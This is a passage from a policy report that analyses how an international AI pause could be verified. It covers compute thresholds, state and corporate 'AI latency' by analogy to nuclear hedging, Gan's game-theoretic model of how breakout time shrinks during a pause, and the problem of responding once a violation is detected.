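The fourth row uses the estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The last row assumes 40 percent utilisation, which is probably generous for reinforcement learning. Using a million dollars' worth of chip time on an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would take 21 months, so a cheat with the budget OpenAI imagined would need a larger cluster, which the treaty would require it to declare. The jobs in the first three rows would take about an hour or less on those 16 chips.

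Random checks at declared sites would not help much either. In a fleet of a million GB200s, a 95 percent chance of catching a run of 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP before it ends would require about 11 million checks a day, or 11 per chip. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, it would require only 2.6 checks a day across the whole fleet. Only sensors that monitored every chip continuously could check often enough to catch the smaller run, and they would be useful mainly under an agreement that banned all training. If some training were allowed, a short fine-tuning job would look much like the permitted ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* focuses on pretraining but says that an agreement may eventually have to cover post-training too.

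Larger filtered models might be easier to police. In the protein study, the compute needed to restore the missing ability rose between 32-fold and 83-fold as models grew 20-fold, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters. If that trend continued to a trillion parameters, restoring the ability would take roughly 10²² to 10²³ FLOP, which would cost tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and cross the monitoring threshold. This is a very long extrapolation from small, specialised models. If it holds even roughly, though, filtering a frontier model's training data would force a cheat to use enough compute for inspectors to have a chance of noticing, which no safeguard added after training has done.

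For smaller training runs, the parties would have to control which models people may hold, and test those models by trying to make them dangerous. The draft treaty allows up to 10²³ FLOP of further training on an older model. Evaluators could do that much training in about three days on 1,000 H100s, for about $280,000.

Evaluators would also need a margin for better methods. If fine-tuning became three times as efficient each year, as training has done, 10²³ FLOP would go as far in two years as 9 × 10²³ does now. Testing with 10²⁴ FLOP would cover that and cost about $2.8 million per attempt. That is affordable for the few dozen models that matter most, but the result would be reliable only if the evaluators' training data were as good as the cheat's. For biological weapons, evaluators would have to assemble the dataset that the agreement was trying to keep others from obtaining.

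## Can a state hedge in AI as some have with nuclear technology?

A government that accepts a limit can still invest in being able to exceed it quickly. State latency is a state's ability to quickly build a capability it does not have. A government hedges when it deliberately keeps or develops that ability as an option without building the capability itself.

In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite asked why forecasts from the 1960s of dozens of nuclear-armed states had not come true. He gave most of the credit to American policy, but he also pointed to hedging, a strategy between pursuing the bomb and giving up the pursuit.

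In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton (2026) give rough estimates of how far a state at each stage is from a weapon: more than two years for a latent state, more than six months for a hedging state, and three to six months for a "threshold" state. They use "latency" only for capacity a country has built up without a plan for weapons. They compare the early stage to the foot of a mountain, where casual walkers share the path with climbers heading for the summit.

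The political scientist Vipin Narang describes three kinds of hedging in his book *Seeking the Bomb*, which Shaw (2022) reviewed in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*. A state that faces no serious threat may practise technical hedging, developing useful technology without ruling weapons out. A threatened state that has a great power's protection may practise insurance hedging, preparing to build a bomb if the protection fails. A threatened state with no protector may practise hard hedging if its politicians do not yet agree on building a bomb.

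### Japan's nuclear option

Japan renounced nuclear weapons while keeping much of what it would need to make them. It has been able to separate plutonium from spent fuel since the 1970s and holds more than 8 tonnes at home, about a thousand significant quantities, all under IAEA safeguards and officially meant for power stations. According to Samuels and Schoff, Japan ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976, after much debate and after the United States had given it far more freedom to reprocess nuclear fuel.

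Narang considers Japan an insurance hedger. Its leaders have told Washington that they would build nuclear weapons if they lacked a firm American guarantee of protection. Whenever the region becomes more dangerous, Japanese politicians hint at the option and the United States repeats its guarantee. One defence minister, Satoshi Morimoto, called the civilian nuclear programme a "latent deterrent".

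Other specialists doubt that Japan ever pursued hedging as a coherent strategy. Levite and Dalton think Japan could probably build a weapon within months, but see little public evidence that it plans to. Japan is close to the threshold on their time scale but may be only latent by their test of intent. Experts still disagree about whether Japan is hedging, even though it is an open democracy where inspectors have worked for decades.

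*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (Fuhrmann, 2024) identifies three ways to gain influence from nuclear latency. A state can threaten to build a bomb, threaten to build one during a war and then use it, or leave rivals unsure whether it already has one. A Yugoslav general openly made the first of these threats in 1977, warning that his country would arm itself if anyone attacked. For such a threat to work, rivals must also believe the implied promise that the state will stay unarmed if left alone.

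NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025) summarises Fuhrmann's evidence that latent states with restrained programmes tend to gain diplomatically, while states that actively pursue weapons risk preventive strikes. Other statistical research, however, suggests that latency invites coercion without deterring anyone.

### How do outsiders judge intent?

IAEA inspectors check whether a state has declared its nuclear material correctly and completely. No international body has a mandate to assess the rest of a weapons programme, such as warhead design. Judging intent is therefore mostly up to governments and their intelligence services.

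Analysts look for choices that make little sense for a power industry, such as producing more material than reactors can use, involving the military, or buying equipment on the black market. Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent was a strong sign because it had no plausible civilian purpose. In 1977, Soviet and American officials discovered that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site, though it had not yet made any highly enriched uranium. They pressed South Africa not to test, but it later built a handful of weapons in secret.

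Estimates of how close a state is to a bomb can also be badly wrong. Iraqi scientists promised Saddam Hussein progress that was technically impossible. Foreign experts may rely on their own country's experience from decades earlier. Fuhrmann cites a 1999 American intelligence estimate that Japan could build a bomb within a year, while other analysts' estimates range from less than six months to two years. The political scientist Scott Sagan concluded in 2010 that any general measure of nuclear latency was probably "a chimera".

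### A proposal for European "AI latency"

In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) want Europe to follow Japan's example in AI. They think Europe can't afford to compete with the leading American and Chinese developers, and cite an estimate that a fully independent European technology industry would cost $300 billion and take ten years. But if Europe only bought foreign AI, losing access would leave it with no alternative. They therefore want Europe to be able to produce a "good enough" substitute quickly in a crisis, rather than a frontier model.

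Under their plan, a permanent programme would distil and adapt the best open-weight models, as Singapore's SEA-LION programme already does on a smaller scale. Participating countries would share datasets and enough computing power for serious pretraining, and would train engineers in every stage of building a model. Governments would buy some open-source AI and practise switching between suppliers. The countries would also agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions or a loss of access that affects critical services. Ward-Jackson and McBride compare this trigger to Article 5 of the NATO treaty, which treats an attack on one ally as an attack on all.

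This is close to insurance hedging, with access to American models in place of American nuclear protection. It would probably bring less leverage than Japan has, because a Japanese bomb would alarm Washington, while a second-rate European model would mainly take some customers from American companies. The plan's main benefit would be that hospitals and ministries could keep working if their suppliers cut them off.

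The same preparations would shorten the breakout time that inspectors enforcing a limit on AI have to worry about. Suppose Europe had 100,000 H100s, enough to do 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. Without experienced staff, it might use five times that compute, including experiments and failed runs, and spend four months on organisation and finishing work. Breakout would take almost nine months. With the plan in place, it might need only twice the compute of the final run and one extra month, or about three months in total. Apart from the 29 days, these numbers are invented. If other governments needed five months to detect the breakout and respond, they could stop Europe only if it had not prepared.

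Whether the substitute would break an agreement depends on the limit. If the parties allowed models of that quality, Europe could lawfully build one, and inspectors would care only about how much further Europe could go. The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would forbid a new substitute as large as DeepSeek's V3.

A pause agreement that took the most capable American models out of service could also set off the plan, because it could interrupt critical services in Europe, which is one of the plan's triggers. Europe would then begin the kind of rapid expansion the agreement was designed to prevent. Negotiators would have to rule this out explicitly.

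### Which parts of AI latency could an agreement cap?

| Component | What outsiders can see | Possible cap |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Numbers and locations, with a registry and inspections | Total number, or number per site |
| Power and buildings | Cooling equipment, grid connections | AI-ready sites, but not electricity in general |
| Engineers | Some employment records and publications | The projects they may work on, but not their knowledge |
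| Open-weight models | Everything published | New releases only |
| Unfinished research | Very little without access to the company | Saved models from partly finished training runs, if inspectors can find them |

A cap on chips would limit a hedging state the most, because every other component is less useful without them, but it would also hurt ordinary users the most. A cap on buildings would be easier to enforce than one on power, since AI servers need unusually dense cooling. At Huawei's data centre campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, analysts used satellite images to distinguish likely AI buildings from almost identical ones with few cooling towers. If someone later converted the other buildings for AI, the new towers would be visible.

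Engineers are the hardest component to limit. Governments could forbid them to train large models, but they would still know how, and lawful work on smaller models would keep their skills fresh.

### How much latent capacity do states have?

Since 2022, 72 percent of new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share of the world total below 5 percent. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) compares the power capacity of data centres of all kinds, including those without AI chips.

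| | Share of AI computing power | Data-centre power, end of 2026 | Time to build a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 56 GW | 24 months |
| China | About 10% | Over 24 GW | Often under 12 months |
| European Union | Under 5% | About 14 GW, including the rest of Europe, the Middle East and Africa | 42 months in Germany |

The construction times are only roughly comparable, because the Chinese figure is the time to deliver a 100-megawatt facility, while the others run from project approval to working chips.

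China's largest AI sites are still small by American standards. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Horinger has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That makes it one of the largest in China, but it has only about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

At 40 percent utilisation, Horinger would need 36 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and Colossus 2 would need about two and a half days. That fourteenfold advantage would matter a great deal in an open race, but if detection and response take several months, either site could finish the run before a response arrived. Export controls can therefore keep China well behind without giving it a long breakout time.

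The gap in size will probably widen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, Horinger would have about 2 percent of the largest site's capacity in early 2028.

China's main shortage is chips. It builds data centres quickly, and many of its existing ones have empty space. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

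Smuggling finished chips has helped China more. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. That implies a total of around 2 million. A tenth of that total, working together, could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks.

Europe has much further to go. Its major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single American site in New Carlisle, Indiana. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building large AI data centres, or "gigafactories", but a year later no construction had begun. South Korea, where many politicians want nuclear latency, had no major publicly known cluster of AI chips in operation.

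These outside estimates are too rough to set precise deadlines. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, so the same training run could take from 20 to 80 days. Published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

### Could hedging make a pause more stable?

In 1984 the disarmament advocate Jonathan Schell proposed that nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. They could still deter an attack, and the risk of accidental nuclear war would fall. Similarly, if every party to an AI pause could catch up quickly, none would need to race in advance, and any that cheated would gain little.

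Suppose a state violating an agreement needs six months to build a forbidden model, and a rival discovers the violation after two. The rival finishes one month behind if it can build its own model in five months, but 14 months behind if it has closed its laboratories and needs 18. A government that fears falling behind may accept a pause only if it can keep its engineers and chips ready.

This argument works only if the forbidden result is a lead over a rival. If the danger is an AI system that nobody can control, or one that helps terrorists make a biological weapon, building a second such system a month later does not undo the harm. A rival that can catch up in five months could also break out in that time. Two governments in that position might each treat a false alarm as a reason to start first, and they would have less time to check whether an alarm was real as AI progresses.

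A pause meant to preserve the balance between rivals can leave both sides with considerable latency, but a pause meant to keep anyone from building a dangerous system has to reduce it. The United States and China might want a pause to do both, and would then have to decide how much of their ability to restart they were willing to give up.

### Why is AI hedging hard to recognise?

Almost everything that shortens an AI breakout also has commercial value, so nothing in AI is as revealing as uranium enriched to 60 percent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. They estimate that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. Companies therefore have a strong financial reason to build quickly, whatever their governments intend.

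Ward-Jackson and McBride see these peacetime returns as an advantage of their plan, since the same engineers would help European businesses every day. But the returns make an inspector's job harder, because an investment that pays for itself is little evidence of intent. Even smuggling, a classic warning sign in the nuclear field, is weak evidence in AI, because Chinese companies have ordinary business reasons to want chips they can't buy under American export controls.

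Inspectors could look instead for choices that lose money under an agreement. During a pause on training, a government might keep a large cluster idle but ready rather than use it to earn money from customers. A company might pay for fast connections across a whole building when slower ones would be enough to serve its customers, or keep a pretraining team with no lawful pretraining to do. Inspectors would have reason to ask about these choices, but the owner might simply expect the pause to end soon.

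It would be safer to base inspections on what a party could do than on what it seems to want. Levite and Dalton consider a ban on nuclear threshold status unworkable and would instead require states near the threshold to be more transparent. In 2009 the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a schedule of how many nuclear weapons each government could produce and how soon. Shaw suggests that such a schedule could determine how strictly inspectors check each state.

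An AI version would list each party's shortest breakout time. A site the size of Colossus 2 would need continuous monitoring, while a country with only 1,000 GB200s might need a thorough check twice a year. Governments would dispute the figures, but the disputes would be over chips and training times, which inspectors can measure much better than intentions.

### Companies can hedge too

Companies own most of the assets that make up a state's AI latency. Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, more than China and the European Union combined. Together with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, it held 71 percent at the end of 2025. Japan's nuclear latency likewise depends on a civilian power industry, but Japanese utilities have never competed to build nuclear weapons the way AI companies compete to build more capable models.

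An AI company may hedge for its own reasons. If it expects a pause to end, it will want to restart before its competitors do. It could keep its best researchers together, prepare training data and test ideas in experiments small enough to be legal. These steps would shorten breakout time even if the company never meant to cheat. A pause with a fixed end date would encourage such preparation, because companies would know when they could use it.

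However, most developers could not break out alone. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Anthropic, for example, uses SpaceX's Colossus 1. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, occupies about a fifth of China's delivered data-centre capacity and rents nearly all of it. If an agreement required owners to report what their tenants were doing, inspectors would have a second source to compare with the developer's account. This would not work at Google, which both develops models and owns the chips it uses.

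Renting chips also complicates comparisons between states. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese companies rent hundreds of thousands of GPUs from Western cloud providers. Those chips would help with a breakout only until the provider noticed or its government cut off access. The engineers and any copied weights would stay in China. Inspectors would therefore need to record where chips are and who uses them, and calculate a state's breakout time with and without the chips it rents abroad.

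## Does breakout time shrink while an agreement is in force?

Breakout time shrinks during an agreement if the parties keep adding chips. A pause can freeze the AI models each side is allowed to have while the data centres that could train better ones keep growing. A party that cheats in the third year can then break out faster than one that cheats in the first. Gan calculates how much faster in his model of two rivals that have paused. In that model, breakout time is how long the country that is behind (the follower) would take to secretly reach the leader's frozen level.

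### How long does catching up take?

The follower advances by doing its own research and by picking up knowledge from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* attributes much of China's progress to diffusion, through distilling American models and using algorithms that American companies discovered.

Suppose the leader stops. Let G be the gap between the two countries on some scale of capability, a the distance the follower covers each month through its own research, and δ (delta) the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month through diffusion. When the remaining gap is g, the follower moves at a + δg a month, so it crosses a small slice of the gap, dg, in dg/(a + δg) months. Adding up the slices from the full gap down to zero gives the catch-up time:

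T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a).

For example, suppose the gap is 30 units, and the follower covers 1 unit a month through its own research and closes 13 percent of the remaining gap each month through diffusion. It starts at 4.9 units a month. If the leader was moving at the same speed before it stopped, the raw lead, G/(a + δG), is 30/4.9, or about 6 months. But the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, because diffusion slows as the gap shrinks. After six months it has covered about 20 units and is moving at only 2.2 a month and still slowing, so the last 10 units take another six months.

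The real figures for the United States and China may be similar. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan uses a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months. By the formula, about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress would then come from diffusion. The share would be 94 percent with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured the share directly.

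### Why the time gets shorter

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, both before and during the pause, and that four times the computing power makes research twice as fast. The follower's own research could therefore double in speed with each year of the pause. While both countries comply, neither uses this extra speed to build better models, and the gap between them stays the same.

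In the example, *a* doubles to 2 units a month after one year and reaches 4 after two. The catch-up time falls from about 12 months at the start to 8.3 after one year and 5.2 after two. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up as AI improves, gives 12 months at the start, 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two.

A detection deadline that works at the start can therefore fail later. If inspectors have a year to find a violation, and they take ten months to find one that began in month 12 of the pause, they have met their deadline, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found it.

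For other forbidden results, breakout time could shrink much faster. Suppose the result is a model whose training run would take a year at the start of the agreement. If the number of chips grows fourfold in a year and better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds, training the same model would take one month. Gan's figures fall more slowly because he counts only growth in computing power and assumes it has diminishing returns.

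### How much monitoring is enough to deter cheating?

Gan also asks when two governments would choose to keep such an agreement. He gives each government the same payoffs, in arbitrary units.

| Outcome for a government | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other side does not answer in time | 3.2 |
| Both sides keep the pause | 2.5 |
| Both sides race | 1.0 |
| It keeps the pause while the other side gets away with cheating | 0.6 |

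A violation found in time leads back to a race, so a party that cheats gets 3.2 if it escapes detection and 1.0 if it doesn't. If it escapes with probability q, cheating is worth 3.2q + 1.0(1 − q) on average. Keeping the pause is worth 2.5, and the two are equal when q is 1.5/2.2, or about 68 percent. A 32 percent chance of detection is therefore just enough to make cheating unattractive.

To turn this into an inspection requirement, let m be the monitoring rate, meaning the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make if someone were cheating. The response window, w, is the catch-up time minus the time a response takes. The chance that a cheat escapes for the whole window is e^(−mw), so deterrence requires

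m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

The symbol ξ (xi) stands for how tempting it is to cheat. Gan's main example sets the response time to zero, which makes the initial window 12 months and the required rate 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a violation.

This standard is very weak if the aim is to stop a breakout. It relies on governments deciding not to try, and an attempt would still succeed 68 percent of the time. That may be acceptable when a violation would make the other side lose its lead. If the forbidden result is an AI system that nobody can control, the parties would want a much higher chance of stopping it. Cutting the success rate to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring.

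### When does the agreement stop being worth its cost?

The required monitoring rate rises as the window shrinks. Each government gains 1.5 units from a mutual pause compared with a race, and Gan assumes that each loses 27 units to monitoring for each finding per month. Neither will therefore accept a monitoring rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter cheating | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
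|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

In Gan's model, a race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both governments would rather race than cooperate with enough monitoring. The shortest window for which monitoring is still worthwhile to them is 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9, after which the model no longer supports voluntary cooperation.

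Even in the first month, about half of all attempts succeed under the most monitoring these governments would pay for. Monitoring would have to cost less than a third of the assumed amount for them to hold the success rate to 10 percent.

Other assumptions move the date a great deal. All the cases below are for a planned pause of 36 months.

| Change to the example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which cooperation holds |
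|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| A response takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| Both sides do the same verified safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |

With cheaper monitoring, the model stops at month 31.8 for a different reason. A follower that started cheating then would need more than the remaining 4.2 months of the pause to catch up. The leader would restart on schedule and keep its lead even if inspectors missed the cheating.

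The safety research in the last row does not slow the follower down. Gan assumes that the agreement commits both countries to equal safety research, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe if they both comply. In his simulation of a 36-month pause, that chance falls by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. He applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk that the payoffs assume for a mutual pause. The lower risk makes cooperation more valuable, so cheating is less tempting and governments will pay more to prevent it.

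But because the temptation is lower, a lower chance of detection is enough to deter. At the minimum monitoring rate, about 73 percent of attempts would succeed, up from 68 percent. Matched safety research would be a good addition to an agreement because it makes a breakout attempt less likely, but it doesn't reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds.

### What if neither side is ahead?

When the parties have equal capabilities, any secret progress puts a cheater ahead immediately, so catch-up time is zero. A more useful measure is how long a cheater would need to gain a decisive lead.

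Suppose a lead is decisive once it equals the progress a country would make in 12 months of full-speed work from the start of the pause. Research speed doubles every year, so t months of work at the start covers a distance proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. For 12 months, that is 1. A country that starts cheating after a year of the pause works twice as fast and needs to cover the same distance:

2 × (2^(t/12) − 1) = 1.

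The solution is t = 7.02 months. After two years, the leading coefficient has risen from 2 to 4, and t falls to 3.86 months. Under Gan's other assumptions, cooperation between equals holds only until month 12.4. If a six-month lead were already decisive, cooperation could never begin.

The window also shrinks when the two sides have similar amounts of computing power, even if one stays ahead. A follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and doesn't need to learn from it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring that follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement would be possible at the assumed cost of monitoring, but one could at least begin if monitoring cost half as much.

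### How far can the model be trusted?

The exact dates deserve little weight. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and strategic control, and the payoffs depend on both. His growth rate may also be too high. His model assumes that computing power grows fourfold a year, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts OpenAI's growth at about 2.2-fold. At that slower rate, under the simple formula, the catch-up time stays above 6.89 months for about 30 months, rather than 17.

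The conclusion that breakout time shrinks is much more reliable, because it assumes only that computing power grows during the pause and that a cheat could use it. Gan tried a version in which AI takes 36 months instead of 18 to go from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists, and the limit moved only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

A more serious problem is that Gan's main example treats overtaking the leader as winning, but in his own simulation the follower can overtake the leader and still lose. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower moves ahead. It then has nobody to learn from, and its own research goes only 13 percent as fast as the leader's would. The leader restarts on schedule and reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6.

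The main example therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. It might be if the follower could use its better models to attack the leader's data centres or military networks before the leader regained the lead. If only the final winner matters, this follower has little reason to cheat, and the window is longer than the model implies.

The same simulation is much less reassuring about dangerous AI. At the start of the pause, the leader would have needed 18 months to reach the top of the scale. After three years of accumulating chips, it would need 3.6 months. Breakout time would have fallen by four-fifths while everyone complied with an agreement meant to keep anyone from building such a system.

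Some of Gan's simplifications make cooperation look easier than it would be. All findings in the model are true and public, so governments never face false alarms. He also keeps the cost of monitoring fixed, although a growing fleet of chips is harder to check. If a fleet of a million GB200s grew to four million, inspectors would need four times as many random checks a day to have the same chance of catching a given training run. A cheat could also finish sooner with the larger fleet.

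The payoffs also assume that governments consider a race less dangerous than it is in the simulation, where a race from the first day has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, a leader that discovered cheating would rather stay paused than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, and cooperation holds only from then until month 10.4. However, Gan leaves out repeated renewals, which could make both governments more willing to cooperate because each would have a future agreement to lose.

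### Why a nuclear freeze keeps better time

The 2015 deal capped Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. While Iran complied, the number of centrifuges and the work each could do stayed the same. Its breakout time, the time needed to make a bomb's worth of material, could hold roughly steady at about a year for as long as the limits lasted.

If the deal had let Iran double its enrichment capacity every year, breakout time would have fallen from 12 months to six after one year and three after two, even if Iran had never enriched more than it was allowed. Breakout time declines in Gan's model for the same reason.

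The closest AI equivalent would be a cap on total computing power. It would have to count performance as well as chips, since owners could otherwise replace old chips with faster ones. With computing power fixed, the follower's research would stay at its original speed and the catch-up time at 12 months. But like a limit on training compute, the cap would have to keep falling to offset better algorithms. Owners would resist these cuts much more than a freeze, because they would lose chips they had already paid for.

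Limiting how many chips may run would do much less to keep breakout time from shrinking than limiting how many exist. A government that decided to cheat could still use its idle chips. The AI Futures Project calls accumulated idle computing power "dry tinder" because it could fuel very rapid progress if the agreement collapsed.

Slowing diffusion would help too. In Gan's model, halving the diffusion rate lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. At first, better protection of algorithms and weights could therefore delay catch-up more than slower chip growth would, though it would not stop the later decline.

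### Review dates and moving deadlines

If the parties won't cap chips, they can shorten the pause or speed up inspections. A pause shorter than the catch-up time protects the leader's position without inspections, because the leader restarts before the follower can pass it. With Gan's numbers, the first pause could last almost 12 months. A second pause starting then would have to end within 8.6 months, and later ones would have to be even shorter.

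This works only if the parties can confirm at each review that nobody has cheated. Otherwise a follower that secretly started work during the first pause could continue through the second, and the two short pauses would amount to one long one. The parties would have to do the thorough check just before each renewal, when a government can still decline to renew without accusing anyone.

Inspection deadlines could also shorten on a schedule. If a response takes three months, inspectors in Gan's example must find a violation within 9 months at the start, within 5.6 months after one year and within 2.7 months after two. Under the earlier rule of at least four checks per breakout time, they would check every three months at first, every nine weeks after one year and every six weeks after two.

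The agreement could use a formula to set the interval between inspections based on the number of chips in the registry, so the parties would not have to renegotiate whenever someone opened a data centre. Inspections would become more frequent as the number of chips grew, and a government could limit this increase by adding fewer chips. The parties would still need to review the formula regularly because the registry would not show improvements in algorithms.

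### The five-year pause in Plan A

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, is a hard test because its pause is so long. *AI 2040* describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. After a deal in 2029, both raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate until about 2035, when they pause at the level of the best human experts. They use models at that level to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend.

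Computing power keeps growing throughout the plan. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, quotes the plan's figures, which amount to roughly fivefold growth a year from 2030 to 2033 and between 26 percent growth and a doubling each year from 2034 to 2040. At the later rates, computing power would grow to between 3 and 32 times its starting level over the five-year pause, compared with about 1,000 times at Gan's rate.

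If the two sides are equal and a lead worth 12 months of work counts as decisive, five years at Gan's rate would cut breakout time from a year to 16 days. At Plan A's rates, it would fall to between two and a half and seven months. Inspectors could cope with this slower decline by checking every three to seven weeks instead of every three months.

The case of equals fits Plan A better than Gan's main example does. The plan makes all AI research public and narrows the gap in computing power between the United States and China. By Davidson's account, their shares are 80 and 8 percent before the deal, and 35 and 20 percent by 2040. China gains from this, which is one reason it might sign, but both countries would have less time to respond to a violation.

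Davidson himself expects far shorter times. He starts counting in 2030, when the deal begins to hold back software, and assumes computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He also uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the computing power makes progress about five times as fast, while Gan's assumption gives about three times. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Much of the difference comes from the starting date, since most of the growth happens before the pause begins in 2035. But the chips would still exist at that point, and if Davidson is right about their effect, breakout time would be days rather than a year when the pause begins.

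A hidden project would gain much less from this growth, because inspectors would send all new chips to audited sites. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* puts the limit for such a project at about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading laboratories had before the deal. The hidden project's breakout time would shrink mainly because it could read the published research. Breakout time would therefore fall most at declared sites, where continuous monitoring could detect a violation fastest. Monitoring that took a week to produce a credible finding would be fast enough for a breakout of several months, but too slow for one that took a day.

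Plan A's main answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's. The chips would also stop working unless they received regular messages from the rival government. A country that broke the deal would lose the computing power it needed for a fast breakout. Davidson doubts that either side could detect a violation and carry out the threat within days, or would be willing to carry it out.

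He would rather pause hardware growth at first and let software improve slowly. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, from the AI Futures Project, accepts that this approach could address the problem and might be easier to enforce. The group prefers growth in computing power because it expects large models that reason in readable text to be safer than smaller, more efficient ones whose reasoning people can't read. Software improvements would also be more likely to leak to hidden projects.

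Davidson's best argument is that chips are much easier to add later than to remove. Parties that begin with a cap can raise it if monitoring proves fast and reliable, but parties that begin with growth have to persuade owners to destroy very expensive data centres if monitoring falls short. For breakout time, starting with a cap is clearly safer, provided inspectors also keep the number of hidden chips small.

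The length of the pause is also uncertain. Rodriguez and Cox note that the plan allows it to continue indefinitely if researchers have not solved alignment. In Gan's leader-and-follower case, at the middle of Plan A's growth range, the simple formula gives a catch-up time of about six months after a five-year pause and two and a half months after a ten-year pause. *Introducing Plan A* gives another reason not to prolong the pause. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, broke down in 2023 over the war in Ukraine and expired in 2026. If Plan A ended the same way after ten years, both countries would resume racing with far more computing power than they had when the pause began.

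## Would detection leave enough time to respond?

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. Governments were then negotiating a nuclear test ban and arguing mainly about how to catch violations. Iklé thought detection was only half the problem, because a government that expects inspectors to catch it may still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction.

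In an earlier paper for RAND, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Iklé had considered four possible consequences of a violation. World opinion may turn against the violator. The injured country may respond politically, take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go further and leave the violator worse off. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé expected little from world opinion, because memories are short. He also doubted that restoration would deter anyone, because a violator would gain if undetected and be no worse off than before if caught.

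Iklé's objection is too pessimistic if the cheating government values the agreement. In Gan's model of an AI pause, detection leads only to a renewed race, but both governments prefer the pause, so getting caught is still a loss. The objection applies better to a government that signed without wanting the agreement to last.

American officials have judged treaties by whether detection would leave enough time to respond. In 1988 the negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit of the violation. *Senate Executive Report 111-6* applied the same test to the New START treaty in 2010. The test is equivalent to the condition D + L < B, with breakout ending when the violation becomes militarily significant.

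Even if detection leaves enough time to respond, a treaty can fail because no one responds. Woolf (2011) explains in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* that calling a treaty verifiable does not mean the United States would respond to a violation. During the Cold War, many analysts thought the country lacked either the military means or the political will to do so.

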